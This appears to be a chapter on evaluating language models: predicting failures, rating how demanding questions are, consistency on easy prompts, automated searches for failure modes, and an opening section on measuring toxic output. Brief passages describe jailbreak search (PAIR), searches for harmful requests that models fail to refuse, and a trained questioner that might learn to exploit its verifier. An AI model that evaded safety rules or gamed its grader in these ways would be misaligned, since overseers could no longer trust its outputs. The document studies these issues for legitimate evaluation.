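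An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. To build one, a developer collects questions that the model has already answered, grades the answers, and trains a program to predict the grade from the question. The assessor can then estimate the chance of success on a new question without running the model. If the chance is low, a company could send the question to a different model or to a person.

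### Two ways to score an assessor

Suppose an assessor gives five questions success probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and the model gets the 70% and 20% questions wrong. There are six ways to pair a question it got right with one it got wrong. In five of them, the assessor gave the higher probability to the question the model got right (the exception is the pair with 60% and 70%). This share, 5/6 or 0.83, is usually called AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell future successes from failures. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, with ties counting as half.

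An assessor is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the model is right. For example, the model should get about 70 of every 100 questions right when the assessor gave each a 70% chance. The expected calibration error is calculated by grouping questions into bands by predicted probability and finding the gap in each band between the average prediction and the share answered correctly. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each band.

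An assessor can have a calibration error of zero and still have a low AUROC. In the running example, the model got 900 of 1,000 questions right, including 25 of the 50 about law in Bangla. An assessor that gave every question a 90% chance of being answered correctly would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. One that gave the Bangla law questions 50% and the others 92.1% would also have a calibration error of zero. Knowing about this serious blind spot would raise its AUROC only to 0.61, because 75 of the 100 errors lie elsewhere.

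If the assessor is too optimistic and gives the Bangla law questions a 70% chance of being answered correctly, the AUROC does not change, because the order of the questions is the same. The calibration error rises to 0.01, because the assessor is wrong by 20 points on only 5% of the questions. A developer who saw only that figure would think the assessor nearly perfect.

### Rating questions by what they demand

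Most assessors use the question's text or an embedding of it. They tend to do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question, and a developer cannot easily see why they predict a failure. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), which rates every question on 18 scales that a person can understand.

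Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and picking out relevant information. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared in books or online. Volume is how long the work takes, so ten easy sums in one exercise score higher than one. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

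Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. In a classic test of social understanding, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers wanted a 4 on one scale to mean the same as a 4 on another, so they based the levels on what share of people could answer a question. A question's level is the lowest l for which a random group of 10ˡ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. (The paper has "highest" instead of "lowest", but this must be a mistake, since a larger group is always more likely to include such a person.) By the rule of three, at least 3 people in 10,000 but fewer than 3 in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question. The researchers used this definition as a rule of thumb when writing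 the rubrics, the instructions for rating, and left proper calibration of the levels to later work.

GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, with three people rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 counts as good. People who helped write the rubrics may agree with each other more than outsiders would, so this result probably overstates how clear the rubrics are.

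### Reading a model's ability from its results

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale by plotting its success rate at each level. Most questions make several demands, so a model might fail a question with a level 2 demand for logic because the question also has a level 5 demand for medical knowledge. They therefore count a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that scale.

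For example, Zhou and colleagues list the levels of one question in the collection, about a 58-year-old man, as 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 2 for quantitative reasoning, with nothing else above 3. The question therefore counts only towards the applied-science scale, and they don't treat a failure on it as evidence of weak reasoning.

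They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates,

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(x − a))),

where x is the level of demand, a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply success falls. The model's ability is the area under the curve from zero upwards, which is close to a if the model nearly always succeeds at level 0. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It succeeds about half the time on questions at that level, more often on easier ones and less often on harder ones.

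Unlike an average score, an ability does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions on that scale right. Copying the 699 level 5 questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same.

A developer can compare a model's abilities with a question's demands. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. The question about the 58-year-old man requires levels 2 and 3 in these, so reasoning is unlikely to be the obstacle. The obstacle is probably the level 5 demand for applied science, since small and distilled models scored lower on the knowledge scales than large ones. Giving the model a medical reference would help it answer such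 questions more than giving it extra time to reason.

The same comparison explains why this model's scores on four supposed tests of reasoning differ so much. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically need level 2 or less on the reasoning scales, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, where some demands reach level 4 or 5. It got 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that require less reasoning than the easy half but much more scientific knowledge.

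### How well the demand levels predict failure

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models directly on the 19 numbers for each question, without using the ability curves. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of tests, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3 and then whether the question is multiple-choice. Once the questions have been rated, training takes about four seconds on a laptop.

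They compared it with two assessors that work from the text. One is a random forest. Its input is the average, across the words in the question, of a fixed list of numbers for each word. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict success. The fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The researchers tested each assessor on held-out questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of its training, and then on whole benchmarks left out. The last test is closest to what a developer faces when users bring something new. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

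| Assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks | Calibration error, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Word averages | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked questions no better than the trained language model. They did better than the text-based assessors on new material, where the word averages did slightly worse than guessing. Those assessors had presumably learned which topics and phrasings went with failure in the old benchmarks, and those associations did not hold in the new material.

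A 2025 preprint of the same study breaks the average down by model and shows a difference between kinds of model. On new benchmarks, the demand levels predicted GPT-4o's errors with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the trained Llama. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figures were 0.71 and 0.70. The gains were also small, between 0.01 and 0.04, for the other five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The leading models are now all reasoning models, so the method's main advantage was smallest for the kind of model where developers most need it.

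An assessor doesn't need all 19 numbers. With only six, its AUROC on familiar tasks fell by at most a few hundredths for the leading models. On new benchmarks, o1's failures were slightly easier to predict with six numbers (0.74) than with all 19 (0.71). Atypicality, volume and unguessability by themselves gave fairly good predictions, so an assessor partly learns the format of a test, such as whether the model could have guessed the answer.

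### What the ratings showed about benchmarks

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark tests what its makers claim. Zhou and colleagues required the demand for the claimed ability to average at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the test can separate stronger models from weaker ones. They also required every unrelated demand to average less than 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

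In MedCalcBench, which is described as a test of medical calculation, the only demand that passed the first check was attention, meaning the need to find the relevant details in a long text. The questions in three benchmarks of reasoning about time varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge they required. The questions in a civil service examination described as a test of logic varied most in how much applied and social science they required.

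Breaking results down by benchmark or skill can therefore mislead a developer about the cause of a weakness. If a model does badly on MedCalcBench, its developer might add medical textbooks to the training data when the problem is that the model loses track of details in the patient's notes. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, though. MedCalcBench's demand for attention averages exactly 2.0, and a slightly stricter rule would have classified the benchmark as measuring nothing.

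### What the scales leave out

None of the scales covers the language a question is written in. The same legal question in English and in Bangla would presumably get nearly the same levels, except perhaps for atypicality, and so nearly the same predicted chance of success. An assessor built on these scales could therefore completely miss the blind spot in the running example. The scales also don't cover images. They predict only whether an answer is correct, not whether it is offensive, although Zhou and colleagues hope that others will add scales for safety and fairness.

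One problem with the automatic ratings is that GPT-4o produced them, was one of the two graders and was also one of the models tested. The researchers dropped about 12% of the questions because the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer. GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks. This may be a coincidence, but dropping questions where its success was unclear could have made it easier to predict. Ratings from an open model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4o's did (0.83) and predicted failures about as well, so the approach does not depend on one company's model.

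The more serious limit is the age of the models, the newest of which date from around the start of 2025. The best of them got 84% of the questions right. Few questions were at level 5 or above, but several of the ability scores were higher than 5, so the researchers extrapolated the curve past their hardest questions. A current model would make too few errors on this collection for an assessor to learn much from. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding levels up to 10, which would help with failures on very hard questions, but much of what current models get wrong is easy.

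### Failures on easy questions

A language model that can answer hard questions may still get easy ones wrong, even though people usually assume that someone who can do hard things can do easy ones. A developer therefore can't just find the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail and treat everything below it as safe.

Lexin Zhou and others tested this idea in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared older and newer models from several families on questions of known difficulty for people. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce any range of difficulty in which the models made no errors, or in which people checking the answers reliably caught them. The older models often avoided questions they could not answer, while the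 newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which the people checking frequently missed.

Those models are now several generations old. The 544 easy prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* show how far the problem persists in the models of late 2026, when even the best five average only 86% if they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues calculate this consistency score from six runs of each prompt. If c of the six runs were correct, the chance that four runs drawn at random are all correct is

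C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

This chance is 1 if all six runs are correct and 5/15, or one third, if five are. The score for a family of four related prompts is the product of their four chances. A model that makes one error in a family's 24 runs therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a consistency score of 33%. The measure is harsh, but it suits a company that wants to automate a task and never check the result.

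A model's score can fall because it always fails certain prompts or because it occasionally fails many prompts. Across the 18 models, each cause accounts for roughly half of the shortfall. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, almost all of the shortfall comes from prompts it always fails. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so it got nearly every prompt either always right or always wrong. Asking it the same question again would reveal very few of its errors. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least consistent model, the figures were 84% and 53%, so repeating questions would reveal many of its errors.

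The best models now have something close to a safe region on text. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score was 98% on families about mathematics and following procedures, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only prompts that some earlier model had failed. Its score on vision was 90%, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 62%. More reasoning helps little on vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort improved its consistency from 55% to 98% on the mathematical families, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position or direction (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

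These results also limit how well any assessor based on demand levels could do. The researchers wrote the four prompts in each family to be equally difficult, varying only details such as names or layout, so such an assessor would give all four nearly the same chance of success. Yet a model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the 12 most consistent models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one prompt.

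Different models tended to fail the same prompt, though, so the errors were not random. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three versions together drew 11. Zhou and colleagues used only a model's own results so that their measurements would not change whenever a new model came out. But other models' results may predict failures on easy questions better than any description of what the questions require.

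### How people guess where a model will work

Most users have no assessor, so they see a model answer some questions and form an impression of what else it can do. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people judging how a model would do on one question from its success or failure on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two general benchmarks. People's judgements followed regular patterns that a program could learn to predict.

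But these patterns did not always match how the models behaved. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to use them for.

A more capable model can be worse in use if people trust it on too many questions that it gets wrong, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 questions, people trust a small model with 40, and it gets 39 right and one wrong. A large model impresses them, so they trust it with 90, and it gets 83 right and seven wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the large model scores higher, by 76 to 38. If a wrong answer loses ten points, as it might in medicine, the small model scores higher, by 29 to 13.

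The models that Vafa and colleagues tested are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such benchmarks. But *Humanity's First Exam* found a similar mismatch. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people before selecting the final prompts. People did worst on mathematics and procedures (76% correct) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A user who judged questions by how hard they seemed would tend to trust the model on the ones it was more likely to get wrong.

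This comparison has weaknesses. The models' figures come from only the 136 questions that passed later checks, and all the questions were written to make some model fail. People also worked without calculators or copying and pasting, so some of their errors in mathematics were probably slips. Even on the final questions, a single person was right only 91% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 attempts.

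Other studies also suggest that people are poor at predicting a model's mistakes. According to Zhou and colleagues, players of an online forecasting game run by Nicholas Carlini were only marginally better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. Reading the answer may not help much, because Steyvers and others found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was correct.

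A model could warn its users by expressing doubt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a sign of error.

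## Searching for failures with newly generated questions

Skill trees and assessors both start from questions that the model has already answered. If a benchmark contains no questions about law in Bangla, its results cannot reveal a blind spot there, however carefully a developer sorts them. Developers therefore also search with new questions, using the model's earlier failures to decide what to ask next. Language models can now write these questions for about ten cents each, so a developer can try thousands. Such a search can reach subjects that nobody thought to test, but its error rates are easy to misread because the search targets failures.

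### Tests written by people, then with a language model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineers, who often test a program by checking its outputs without looking at its code. Their tool, CheckList, gives testers a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three kinds of test. The first uses simple examples with known answers. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a message to an airline. The third makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make a program rate it as more positive. Testers can generate hundreds of examples at once by writing templates with interchangeable words.

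Three commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a separate study, 18 participants spent two hours testing a program that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those given a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

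*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool that uses GPT-3 to write tests. GPT-3 reads a few existing tests and proposes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs them all and shows the tester those that the target program fails or nearly fails. The tester keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 then uses as examples for the next round. One tester started from "This is not good", which the program correctly gave no chance of being positive. After three accepted suggestions, the tester had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program rated 94% likely to be positive. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

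A program can still have bugs when testers struggle to find more. AdaTest's developers had repaired a program for six concepts, continuing until they found it difficult to produce more failures. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a later search of the repaired program that quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept.

### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

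*ProbeLLM*, by Yue Huang and others, automates the whole loop. It starts with some benchmark questions that the target model got wrong and generates new ones from there. At each step, it chooses between searching broadly for new topics and searching locally around an earlier question.

For the broad search, ProbeLLM embeds the questions tried so far and clusters them. It then shows the most central question from each cluster to another language model, the generator, and asks it to write a question on a different topic. For the local search, the generator changes a detail of one earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, but stays on the same topic.

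Every new question becomes a branch from which others can grow. To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM gives each one the score

f/n + β √(log N / n),

where n is the number of questions already generated from the branch, f is how many of those the target model failed, and N is the number generated from the parent branch. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures. The second favours branches that ProbeLLM has hardly tried, and β sets how much this matters.

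Suppose β = 0.5 and the parent has 12 visits, ten to one branch and two to another. The first branch produced six failures and scores 0.6 + 0.5 √(2.48/10), or about 0.85. The second produced one failure and scores 0.5 + 0.5 √(2.48/2), or about 1.06. ProbeLLM extends the second branch even though its failure rate is lower, because that rate is estimated from only two questions. If the model gets the next question right, the second branch falls to about 0.80 and the search returns to the first. ProbeLLM uses the same kind of rule to choose between broad and local search.

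A failure counts only if the reference answer is right, so the generator can search the web or run Python code to work out or check the answer. If its code still fails after three more attempts, ProbeLLM discards the question. It only handles questions with a definite answer, which rules out most offensive text.

### From failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM then clusters the failures based on each question and a description of the error. To name a cluster, it gives a language model a few of the most central failures and several from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. Suppose a cluster contains failures on inheritance law in Bangla, and the nearest successes are about traffic law in Bangla. The name should then mention inheritance, since "law in Bangla" would include questions that the model can answer.

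This comparison helps with the zebra problem, in which a set of failures suggests a much broader weakness than exists. But the developer still has to measure the lift on new questions, because a handful of successes cannot show what share of all matching questions the model fails.

In one failure mode, a user asked the target model for a library database that avoids inconsistent updates. The model created a separate table of authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so anyone correcting an author's name would have to do it in two places. A developer could easily turn this description into a new test.

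### What ProbeLLM found

The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, starting from five benchmarks of general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and common misconceptions. They generated 100 questions from each benchmark for every model. When GPT-5.2 generated the questions, error rates ranged from 31% to 90%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the failures from existing benchmarks formed four clusters averaging 60 questions each, while ProbeLLM's failures formed 19 clusters averaging 13. Both sets contain about 240 clustered failures, so ProbeLLM's higher cluster count is not due to having more failures. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained failures from both.

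Some of the extra clusters may be a product of the search. Local search generates variants of one question, and variants have similar embeddings, so a clustering algorithm will tend to group them. Such a cluster might show only that the model cannot answer that one question, whatever the wording.

ProbeLLM was compared with two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect has a language model name weaknesses and write harder questions about them, while PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt to provoke a bad answer.

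| Method | Error rate across the five benchmarks | Failures in no cluster |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35–46% | 77% |
| AutoDetect | 38–67% | 61% |
| ProbeLLM | 71–90% | 37% |

PAIR was originally designed to make models break their safety rules, so the researchers treat it more as a reference point than as a competitor. The last column also depends on the target model. Of the failures ProbeLLM found, 32% belonged to no cluster for Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with about half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

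Five people with training in computer science checked the output. In one test, they saw four failures from a cluster and one from elsewhere, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The odd one would be very easy to spot if the cluster contained only variants of one question, so the test doesn't show whether the clusters are general weaknesses.

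Further experiments varied the settings. Searching deeper raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks. Questions that the generator built with web search or Python produced more failures than simple rewordings did. The balance between broad and local search had no clear relation to the error rate. The clusters were fairly stable. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. None of these experiments removed a component, such as the descriptions of errors or the comparison with successes, so it is unclear how much each component contributes.

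### Searching for topics that surprise

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches for whole topics instead of single questions. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics at a time, such as "Fordism", and writes 50 questions about each from Wikipedia articles that the tested models cannot see. Given a tested model's accuracy on each topic, it then proposes five more, for eight rounds. A topic counts as important enough only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

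At the end, AutoBencher runs 17 models on the surviving topics and picks the one with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy. Li and colleagues also predict each model's accuracy on a topic from its results on older benchmarks. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, so a topic on which the models rank in the expected order has a novelty near zero. The chosen topics in history, economics and science scored about 0.4, compared with 0.05 to 0.22 for existing tests in those subjects.

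Gemini Pro, a Google model of the time, did unexpectedly badly on all three topics. To check that the topics caused the poor results, rather than the way GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, Li and colleagues paid people to write roughly 50 questions on each topic using Wikipedia. The ranks below are out of 17 models.

| Topic | Gemini Pro's usual rank in the subject | Its rank on GPT-4 Turbo's questions | Its rank on people's questions | Best model's error rate, GPT-4 Turbo's questions | Best model's error rate, people's questions |
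|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordism | 6 | 15 | 15 | 32% | 13% |
| Secret societies | 6 | 16 | 8 | 44% | 27% |
| Permian extinction | 7 | 14 | 5 | 48% | 27% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their discoveries still hold when people write the questions. This is partly true for the models as a group, since their rankings on people's questions were still more surprising than those on existing tests. But Gemini Pro remained weak only on Fordism, and it did slightly better than usual on the Permian extinction. Ranks based on 50 questions are noisy, so the other two weaknesses could still be real, but a developer who had started collecting articles on the Permian extinction to retrain the model would probably have wasted the effort. All three topics were also much easier when people wrote the questions, so much of the difficulty apparently came from the details GPT-4 Turbo asked about, such as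 the exact ratio of carbon isotopes in buried sediment.

### Searching for new kinds of task

Both of these methods stay close to school subjects and existing benchmarks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let a language model invent the tasks too. The generator receives a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a small program, with instructions, several examples and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the target model solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. The generator keeps a task if it seems interestingly new compared with the most similar earlier tasks, without using a numerical objective.

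GPT-4o, acting as both generator and target, produced 1,330 new tasks in 5,000 attempts. The tasks fell into 25 clusters, from number puzzles to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed some very simple tasks. One was to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", and GPT-4o did not replace "dog".

About a fifth of the proposals were still new when the search ended, so there were more tasks to find. The search also covered only the kinds of tasks GPT-4o tends to propose. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated tasks for the same target, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 clusters, many of them more abstract, such as designing languages that combine several cultures. A simpler task asked for a cipher made from the names of colours, and GPT-4o used animals instead. Lu and colleagues recommend using several generators.

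### Yield and prevalence

The yield of a search is the share of its questions that the model fails. A good search has a high yield by design, because it concentrates its questions where the model does badly. The yield is therefore very weak evidence of how common errors are in real use.

In the running example, the model gets half of the Bangla law questions wrong and 7.9% of the others, for an overall error rate of 10%. If a search finds this blind spot and takes 80% of its questions from it, the error rate on its questions will be about 42%. This rate depends on how the search distributes its questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong in real use. If Bangla law makes up one real request in 10,000, the blind spot accounts for one wrong answer in 20,000 requests.

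Early experiments show how much the results can depend on the test questions. One research model tested in CheckList failed 85% of the templates in which a negation at the end reverses the meaning, yet it was 91.5% accurate on ordinary film reviews that contained a negation. A commercial program made errors on 0% of CheckList's templates for one topic and 4% for another, but people using AdaTest found many failures in both topics within minutes. None of these figures measures how often a program would misjudge a customer's review.

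Yields do not rank models fairly either. Suppose model A fails half of the Bangla law questions and 2% of the rest, while model B fails 10% of everything. On the 1,000-question test, A has an error rate of 4.4% and B has one of 10%. A search that draws 80% of its questions from each model's weakest area will find failures on about 40% of its questions for A and 10% for B. A then looks four times as bad as B, despite its lower error rate on the test, because its errors are concentrated in one area and so are easier to find.

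A comparison of models on the same questions is still biased if the search for those questions used only some of the models. Li and colleagues also used AutoBencher to find kinds of harmful request that models fail to refuse. They searched for failures in five models, then tested those five and five others on the resulting requests. The five models used in the search refused these requests 3 to 30 percentage points less often than they refused those in HarmBench, a fixed set of harmful requests. Four of the other five refused them more often than those in HarmBench. The exception was GPT-4o, whose smaller version had been used in the search.

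The models' ranking changed as a result. GPT-4 Turbo, which the search targeted, refused 90% of the requests in HarmBench and 60% of AutoBencher's, while Llama 3 70B, which it did not target, refused 64% and 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the Llama models did well because the search had not looked for their weaknesses.

The measured error rate also depends on which model generates the questions. In a follow-up test of ProbeLLM on four benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 31% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Its error rate was the lowest of four models with Claude's questions, but with Llama's it was level with DeepSeek-V3.2's and ten points higher than GPT-5.2's. The researchers take the results as evidence that ProbeLLM works with any generator. It does find failures with each generator tested, but a developer could not report either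 percentage as Gemini's error rate.

A search can still show that a failure exists, which is often what a developer needs to know first. To learn how common the failure is, the developer has to describe the pattern, sample real requests without regard to the model's performance, and count how many match the description and how many of those the model gets wrong.

### Faulty questions and wrong reference answers

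Wrong reference answers distort the results of a search as they do those of a benchmark, and in both cases the distortion is larger for better models. The five annotators accepted about 94% of ProbeLLM's reference answers. If the other 6% are wrong and always cause the target model to be marked wrong, they would account for about 8% of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, which had an average error rate of 80%, and about 22% of the failures of GPT-5.2, which had an error rate of 29% in a later run.

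An adaptive search can also concentrate on these mistakes. If the generator often gets the reference answer wrong in some branch, that branch will show many failures, and ProbeLLM's selection rule will choose it for more questions. The score doesn't distinguish topics where the target model is weak from topics where the generator is weak. This may be why the older Llama generator produced higher error rates than Claude did for all four models, although the researchers did not report a separate check of Llama's reference answers.

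The usual human checks miss some of these faults. For AutoBencher's knowledge questions, crowd workers read a passage from Wikipedia and judged whether it supported the reference answer. They found errors in about 3% of the economics questions and 7% of the history and science questions. But a passage can support the reference answer even when other answers are equally good. One question asks for a by-product of Henry Ford's decision to raise his workers' wages, and the reference answer is that they could afford to become customers. The answer that fewer workers quit would also be right, but the grader might well mark it wrong.

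A question can also contradict itself. People judged 92% of the tasks invented by GPT-4o to be clear and valid, but one that Lu and colleagues present as a surprising success asks for a description of a solid from three views that seem inconsistent. The front view seems to show a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, seven units in total, while the side view is five units high. GPT-4o described a pyramid three units high with a total height of five, and the automatic grader accepted this. The grader agreed with people fairly well overall (an F1 of 0.86), but it agreed less on the hardest tasks and was slightly lenient, which hides failures.

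In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (2026), Jain, Yang and colleagues build a check for faulty questions into the search. They train one model, the questioner, to write questions about photographs that a second model will answer incorrectly. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. The questioner loses points for an invalid question and gains points only if the question is valid and the answer is wrong. It gains more if the question differs in meaning from earlier failures on the same photograph and begins with an uncommon phrase.

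The training can reward a question because the verifier mistakenly judges it valid or mistakenly judges the answer wrong, so the questioner could learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues therefore used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the final scores, and compared its judgements with people's. Gemini and people agreed on 80% of judgements about validity and 75% of those about whether the answer was wrong. The researchers call this strong agreement. But only 32% of an untrained questioner's valid questions drew wrong answers, so a grader that marked every answer correct would have agreed with Gemini on the other 68%.

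Reading the failures is still the simplest safeguard. In AdaTest, a person approves every test, which catches mistakes such as GPT-3's suggestion that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. A developer who knows the subject would not need to read thousands of questions, because ten failures from each reported pattern would expose most patterns caused mainly by bad reference answers.

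### Questions the generator cannot write

A generator that shares the target's gaps in knowledge will not write questions about them, or will accept wrong answers as correct. Li and colleagues showed the first effect by having GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without the Wikipedia articles. The two best models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo itself, answered every question correctly, and half of all the models got more than 95% right. When GPT-4 Turbo had the articles, the best model got 32% wrong.

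They also checked whether models do better on questions written by a model from their own family. Claude 3 Opus outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on GPT-4 Turbo's questions, and the GPT and Claude models ranked in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead. This makes such a bias less likely to explain the ranking of those two families, but it cannot reveal topics that neither generator covers.

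Testing across languages is harder because AutoBencher writes each question in English and has a language model translate it. Li and colleagues warn that this is unreliable for languages with little text online. If the translator confuses two legal terms in Bangla, the target model may answer the mistranslated question sensibly and still be marked wrong. The translator may also mistranslate the reference answer. A developer could find a cluster of failures on law in Bangla and not know whether the translator or the target model caused it until a Bangla-speaking lawyer had read the questions.

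## Measuring offensive and other unwanted content

A developer who wants to know where a model insults people has no set of correct answers to compare its replies with. People disagree about what is offensive, and developers set different standards. Unwanted replies are also rare in a well-trained chatbot, so a grader that is nearly always right can still flag more acceptable replies than unwanted ones.

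Researchers have not settled on categories for unwanted content. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) reviews 372 studies of language models and harmful content, and sorts the content into four overlapping types: toxic, harassing, offensive and biased. It includes a definition from Google's Jigsaw unit that covers disrespectful remarks that drive people out of a conversation, and one from Meta that covers hostile attacks on people for characteristics such as race, caste or disability. A reply that calls the user an idiot fits the first definition but not the second, so two developers could report different rates for the same outputs. Most of the studies dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label than other harms, and fewer dealt with harassment.

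### The first large tests

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models each write 25 new endings for every first half. They scored the endings with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The score is the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

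Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. They also counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic ending, meaning one that scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, the largest of the five models, the expected maximum was 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.52 after innocuous ones, and half of the innocuous prompts led to at least one toxic ending. Some prompts led every model to produce highly toxic text even though they contained nothing more offensive than an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

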